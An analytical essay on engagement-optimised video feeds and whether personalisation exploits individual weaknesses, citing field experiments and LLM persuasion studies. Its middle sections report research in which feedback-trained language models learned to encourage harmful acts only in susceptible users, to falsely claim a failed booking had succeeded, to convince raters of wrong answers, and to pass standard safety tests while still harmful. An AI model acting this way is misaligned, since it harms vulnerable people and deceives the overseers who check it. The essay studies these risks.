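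Training on weeks of retention is difficult because returns are infrequent, delayed and hard to trace to particular recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest deals with this by rewarding recommendations for actions later in the same session, such as saving an image, that tend to precede a return. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than others, although this is a correlation. *SaFRO* (2026), about Kuaishou's search service, instead tests methods with a simulator that predicts whether someone will return the next day.

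These papers don't show how far ahead TikTok's own recommender optimizes. A gain in retention also doesn't show whether a system changed people's tastes or served their existing tastes better.

### What happens to real viewers

Of these studies, the one of the celebrity sleep campaign on a Chinese app comes closest to a randomised test of the loop. The campaign raised late-night use for at least eight weeks by boosting one clip per user, out of about 400 videos a day.

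Only 18.5% of the users assigned to the boost received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the others. Luo and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the people who received a clip because of the boost, and estimate that their late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign. That percentage is probably too high, because those people were already on the app at night, so their normal late-night use was higher than the average the increase is compared with. That average covers all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at that hour during the campaign.

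The researchers' explanation is that the campaign let the feed detect tastes that viewers already had. But in almost every category, people also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered, which could mean the campaign had changed them. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had instead become better at choosing videos within each category, though they cannot rule out that people became more attached to the app. They did not measure the campaign's effect on well-being.

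In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted an economic model of addiction to two sets of viewing records. In the model, the more someone has watched, the more rewarding further viewing becomes. They report that within one sitting, people's response rose for an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other before fatigue set in.

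These records can't show that watching caused the rise, because someone in the mood for videos will watch both the earlier and the later ones for longer. The researchers also set the stock to shrink by 90% with each video. If watch times are similar, the most recent video accounts for about 90% of the stock, so the stock is a poor measure of several minutes' viewing.

People used TikTok and Douyin less in the experiments that reduced personalisation, but the experiments did not test whether a particular taste had grown or faded. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which changing the content people saw affected their mood, but it did not involve short videos. In 2025, Masood and colleagues noted that existing TikTok research had not linked changes in a user over time to the videos the app recommended.

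The simulations therefore go far beyond the field evidence. They show that a recommender can learn to change people if changing them is possible and increases its reward, but their designers built in both conditions. The field studies show that a short-video company has trained a system on return visits and that a small change in exposure can alter viewing for weeks. They do not show a short-video recommender giving up watch time now to make someone easier to retain later, and they do not provide a value of c for any real subject.

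Researchers could estimate c with a harmless topic such as chess. They could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to see extra chess videos for a month, then show everyone the same 50 videos in the same order. The recommender would have no influence over this test, so if the first half spent longer on the chess videos, the extra videos would have changed their response. Repeating the test after a month without chess videos would show how much of the change remained.

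## What follows when an optimiser searches for each person's weaknesses instead of shared ones?

A short-video feed works on one viewer at a time, whether it discovers a susceptibility or strengthens it. Most businesses that profit from impulses have looked for ones that many people share. A sweet manufacturer sells the same bar to millions, so it needs a recipe that suits a common liking for sugar and fat, and can spend years refining the recipe with tasting panels and sales figures. Slot machine designers do much the same with lights, sounds and near misses. A feed can look for a different stimulus for each viewer and find an effective one within an hour.

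### What an individual search gains

The invented scores below show how strongly three kinds of video hold three people, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Best for this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| **Average** | **4.67** | **4** | **5** | **8.67** |

A company that had to show everyone the same kind of video would choose C, which averages 5 but barely holds the attention of two of the three people. Choosing separately for each person raises the average to 8.67.

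No set of scores can make the common choice win. If r(i, s) is how strongly stimulus s holds person i, then

max over s of [average over i of r(i, s)] ≤ average over i of [max over s of r(i, s)].

The left side is the average score when everyone gets the best common stimulus, and the right side is the average when each person gets their own favourite. Nobody's score for a common stimulus can be higher than their score for their favourite, so the average can't be higher either. The gain disappears if everyone has the same favourite, even if they differ in other ways. If all three people liked C best, an individual search would choose C for each of them.

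While it searches, the feed also shows people videos that score poorly with them. Suppose it tries each kind of video once on each person and then sticks with that person's best, while a rival that already has the averages always plays C. After three videos, the feed's total averages 13.7 points per person and the rival's is 15. The feed takes the lead on the fourth video, by 22.3 to 20. If there were 97 more kinds to try, each scoring 2 with everyone, the feed wouldn't catch up until the 180th video, after half an hour at ten seconds per video.

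Real viewers' responses are noisy, which slows the search, but a recommender can skip most of the tests by using records from similar viewers. To find each customer's weaknesses, a sweet manufacturer would have to make 100 different bars for each customer and watch them being eaten.

### From arithmetic to a worry

The inequality applies to a love of chess as much as to a weakness. It takes four further premises to reach a worrying conclusion:

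- People differ in their weak points.
- Feedback reveals those weak points quickly.
- The optimiser's objective does not penalise exploiting them.
- Averages and tests on typical users miss the harm.

If all four premises are true, an optimiser can exploit weaknesses its designers never had in mind, and their usual tests will not show it. The evidence for the premises is uneven.

### Feeds without personalisation

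Experiments that turn personalisation off suggest that a feed loses a good deal by ignoring who is watching, which it wouldn't if everyone had the same favourites. The TikTok users in *For you vs. for everyone*, for example, used the app less with personalisation off.

*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a larger, two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union. This is apparently the trial that researchers had presented at SIPS while it was still running. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use of TikTok, and participants felt that the algorithm adapted to them less. It had no measurable effect on their mental health or on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people on the other political side.

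In the Douyin experiment in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, one group switched personalisation off for four weeks and another stopped using the app altogether. The group without personalisation came to think worse of the app and used it less afterwards. The group that had stopped went back to using it about as much as the control group, and reported worse mental health. One possible explanation is that people who stay away remember the feed at its best, while people who spend a month with a worse feed learn how little they want the app without personalisation.

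Even simple matching can keep people watching. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 popular short videos from five categories. Everyone's opening feed drew equally from all five, but the researchers varied how the system chose what came after a video. When it offered similar videos, people watched for longer in total and were less likely to stop after one video.

These findings support the premise that different things hold different people's attention. They are much weaker evidence that people differ in what harms them. A feed that recommends chess videos to one person and dumpling videos to another would also lose viewers if it stopped personalising, even though neither interest is a weakness.

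### Does tailoring make people easier to persuade?

The estimates and tests in earlier sections show that a feed can pick up a viewer's consistent response within a few hundred videos. Researchers have separately tested how much knowing about a person helps to persuade them, by comparing language models given information about someone with models given none, but the results conflict.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises two results in favour of tailoring. In four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT tailored to the reader, on topics such as exercise and charity, had more influence than generic ones. In a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate when it had information about its opponent. Its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such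 information. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information contributed.

A far larger study found that tailoring adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They tried three ways of personalising the models' arguments:

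1. They put the person's initial opinion, and the person's reasons for it, in the model's instructions.
2. They trained models on conversations accompanied by such information and by details such as age, gender and party.
3. They trained a second model on the same information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

The three personalisation methods moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and none added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the 8.34 it achieved with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

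Political arguments seem to have a common favourite, in the terms of the table above. If a stream of facts is close to the best approach for nearly everyone, searching for the best approach for each person can add little. Videos are probably different, since people's favourite subjects vary widely, but the result is still a reason not to assume that knowing more about a person always brings much more influence.

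A wrong guess about a person can also be less effective than no personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two experiments, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. The table shows the same risk, because person 1 would score only 2 if the feed classified her as person 2, but 3 with the common choice.

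Research on this is still limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

#### A chatbot that could read heart rates

Most of these studies tailored messages to a profile, such as a person's age or opinions, whereas a feed responds to what the person does from moment to moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to how a feed works by using a chatbot that received people's physiological readings.

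Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. They rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 in those conversations and 2.33 when it had no readings. Later, the experimenter told them about the sensors and they had two more conversations. Across the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without.

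The sample is small, and the readings may not explain the difference. The chatbot that received them was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and Wei and colleagues removed the readings and instructions together. The chatbot with readings asked fewer questions and made more statements. If that blunter style persuaded people, the chatbot could have used it on everyone without any readings. A better comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions but another participant's readings. If it persuaded people just as well, the personal data had contributed nothing.

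Unlike a feed, none of these persuaders had hundreds of chances an hour to try something on the same person and keep whatever worked. So the small gains from profiles don't rule out larger gains from repeated trials.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

The clearest demonstration that an optimiser can find a minority's weakness by itself comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers then trained the model towards replies with high ratings and away from those with low ones.

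In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The background descriptions of this minority hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

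A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a reply earns one point if the user approves and loses one if not. The susceptible 2% approve only of encouragement, and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. The average scores are

encouraging everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96

advising everyone soundly: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

giving each group what it approves of: 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.

An optimiser that had to reply to everyone in the same way would settle on sound advice and never exploit the weakness. A model that can tell which users have the weakness gains another 0.04 by harming one user in 50. It can do this because of the same ability that lets a chatbot suit its advice to each person.

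The model had users to target because the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. They argue that a small minority of real people would plausibly do the same. The two groups also had different descriptions, but the model still learned to target the minority when the descriptions did not identify them as gullible. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour when they trained larger models from another family, Gemma 2.

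A feed selects videos instead of writing replies, and it learns mostly from people's viewing rather than their approval. These differences are important, but a feed still has the two features that mattered here, which are a reward that some people give for the wrong things and enough information to recognise those people.

#### What a penalty can do

TikTok's objective partly accounts for exploitation, because its survey model penalises unsuitable videos, but not suitable ones that harm a particular viewer.

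Williams and colleagues tried to correct their models in two ways. They mixed in conversations from standard safety training, which had little effect even when these made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings but backfired when the chatbot had to book travel and its booking tool failed. The chatbot trained without the screen learned to claim that the booking had gone through, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of the trip, which the screening model was less likely to flag as harmful.

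Training real systems on real people's reactions can have similar side effects. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate, although nobody had asked for falsehoods, because the objective did not penalise them.

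#### Evidence since 2024

Later work has looked more at how people respond to manipulation than at whether training produces it. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) gave 120 participants either neutral replies or replies that used tactics such as emotional urgency or appeals to authority. It reports that the effects on behaviour lasted beyond the conversation. Because the researchers produced the manipulative replies deliberately, the experiment can't show that a model would learn to write them or to aim them at the most susceptible participants.

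Unlike the simulation, a study by Wen and colleagues involved learned behaviour and real people. It found that training on human ratings could lead models to convince raters that wrong answers were right. Those raters were paid, and Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the person rating it. It can therefore exploit only the mistakes that raters have in common, whereas a model that learns from its own users can adapt to each one.

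### Why averages miss a small group

Williams and colleagues also ran their manipulative models through standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of the users in training had been susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original. The test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores of models that were still harmful.

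Experiments on people can miss a small group too. Suppose personalisation lowers the mental health of 2% of TikTok users by a full standard deviation, which is a large effect, and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average falls by only

0.02 × 1 = 0.02 standard deviations.

With 612 people in two equal groups, as in Masciantonio and Gugushvili's experiment, the margin of error would be about 0.16 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for how people felt beforehand. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 38,000 people. Their result is good evidence against a large effect on the average user over two weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about effects on a vulnerable minority.

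Large companies could detect such effects. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about one million users each, in which each group saw more of one category, such as television series. With groups that large, the margin of error is about 0.003 standard deviations. But the experiment was about what people watched, and a company that wanted to detect harm would also have to ask viewers how they felt.

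A company could also list the accounts whose feeds are more than 70% sad videos and have clinicians review a sample, instead of relying on averages. The fourth premise therefore holds for common tests, but not for every test a company could run.

Personalised feeds are harder for outsiders to audit. An inspector can examine one slot machine and learn about every machine of that model, but each viewer's feed is different. A test account that behaves like a typical viewer will get a typical feed. Researchers were able to use test accounts to find out what TikTok shows people who linger on sad videos because they had thought of sadness in advance. If a viewer's weakness is unusual, auditors may not think to imitate it.

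### Harmless matches and the option to leave

Most of what a feed matches to people is harmless or welcome, which is the strongest reason not to treat every successful match as exploitation. Personalisation also lets people find subjects that no programme made for everyone would cover. Participants in *For you vs. for everyone* enjoyed TikTok less without personalisation.

The objection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If personalisation harmed one TikTok user in 500 and pleased the rest, more than two million people would still come to harm. The table also provides no evidence that searching for individual weaknesses is worse for any particular person than searching for shared ones. Cigarettes exploit a widely shared weakness, and they have harmed far more people than a product that exploits a rare weakness could.

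Viewers may struggle to use a feed less even when they want to, although the risk of losing miserable viewers gives the company some reason to treat them well. The Hamilton Project describes an experiment with a feature for limiting one's own social media use. Participants were willing to pay to keep the feature afterwards, which suggests that they didn't find stopping easy. While they were using social media less, they also reported fewer problems such as losing sleep, and slightly better well-being.

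People who left Douyin for a month had worse mental health than the control group, so leaving doesn't always help. They then returned to their usual amount of viewing, so a company could lose users for a while and still have little reason to change their feeds.

### Using the same inference to protect people

A system that can recognise a viewer's weakness could also avoid exploiting it. The feed could use the separated woman's pattern of late nights and breakup videos, which predicts what will keep her watching, to show her fewer breakup videos. Wei and colleagues cite systems that use readings from wearable devices to offer people support when they are stressed.

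More mistakes are also acceptable when protecting a viewer than when excluding someone from a service or making a medical diagnosis. If a feed wrongly showed the songwriter fewer breakup videos, he would lose something he likes, but he could ask for it back.

Searching for each person's weaknesses requires a different objective. Luo and colleagues found that a celebrity sleep campaign on a Chinese app raised people's total use by 2.18% that week, not only their use at night. If their explanation is right, the recommender treated people's response to a health message as another taste to satisfy.

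Building the protective version also creates a risk, because engineers would have to train the system to estimate how much a video will hurt the separated woman. A feed that ranks only by watch time never makes that estimate. Anyone who could change the sign of that term in the ranking score could then target her with the videos expected to hurt her most. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the estimate out of its advertising systems and letting outsiders check how the company uses it.

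### Videos that nobody has made yet

A feed can only choose from videos that exist. It may learn that someone responds to a very particular combination of face, voice and subject, but if nobody has filmed that combination, it can only show something close. This limit matters less when the catalogue holds billions of videos. Creators also make more of whatever gets views, but they have little reason to make a video for one person.

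Generated video could remove the limit. Suppose a clip has five features, such as the subject, the speaker and the music, with ten options each. That makes 100,000 combinations, too many to find in a catalogue or try on one viewer. But if the features work independently, a generator could vary one at a time and test every option in 50 ten-second clips, which would take about eight minutes. Noise in the viewer's responses would make it slower, and some features will matter only in combination.

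Google has applied to patent a service of roughly this kind. Barmack (2026), in *Google's Insane TV Patent Filing*, reports that the application, published in November 2026, describes a channel of AI-generated programmes made for one viewer. The system would draw on the viewer's viewing history, location and behaviour, and adjust the programmes as the viewer responded. It could also insert advertisements and the viewer's own face and voice.

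There is no sign that Google plans to launch a product based on the patent application. The examiner rejected it because it merely combined earlier patents on AI-customised video, personalised recommendation and inserting advertisements. That doesn't mean the idea would fail. Google has until March 2027 to amend the application or appeal. According to PPC Land, Google did receive a patent in January 2026 for replacing an advertiser's web page with one that AI generates for each visitor, partly from their search history.

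Cost is a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated short videos, in September 2025 to compete with TikTok and its rivals for attention (Michigan Public, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026). Six months later, the company announced that it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when AI companies were short of it, and IBTimes UK mentions slowing growth. The cost of each Sora video could be spread over many viewers, but a clip made for one person has to recover its cost in a single viewing.

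A video made for one viewer has no record of how others responded, so the system would have to predict that viewer's response from the content alone, as recommenders already do with new uploads.

Better generators won't necessarily increase the advantage of searching for each person's weaknesses, either. If a generator could produce a video that scored 10 with all three people in the table, the company would do just as well by showing everyone that video. The advantage grows only if better generators improve each person's best video more than they improve the best shared one.

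Chatbots already write each reply for the person who asked instead of choosing from a catalogue, so the simulation by Williams and colleagues is a closer model of generated video than of today's feeds. Generating a clip for one viewer also raises a problem for moderation, because only that viewer can report it if it is harmful, and it was made to keep them watching. When TikTok recommends a harmful clip that thousands of people have watched, any of them can report it.
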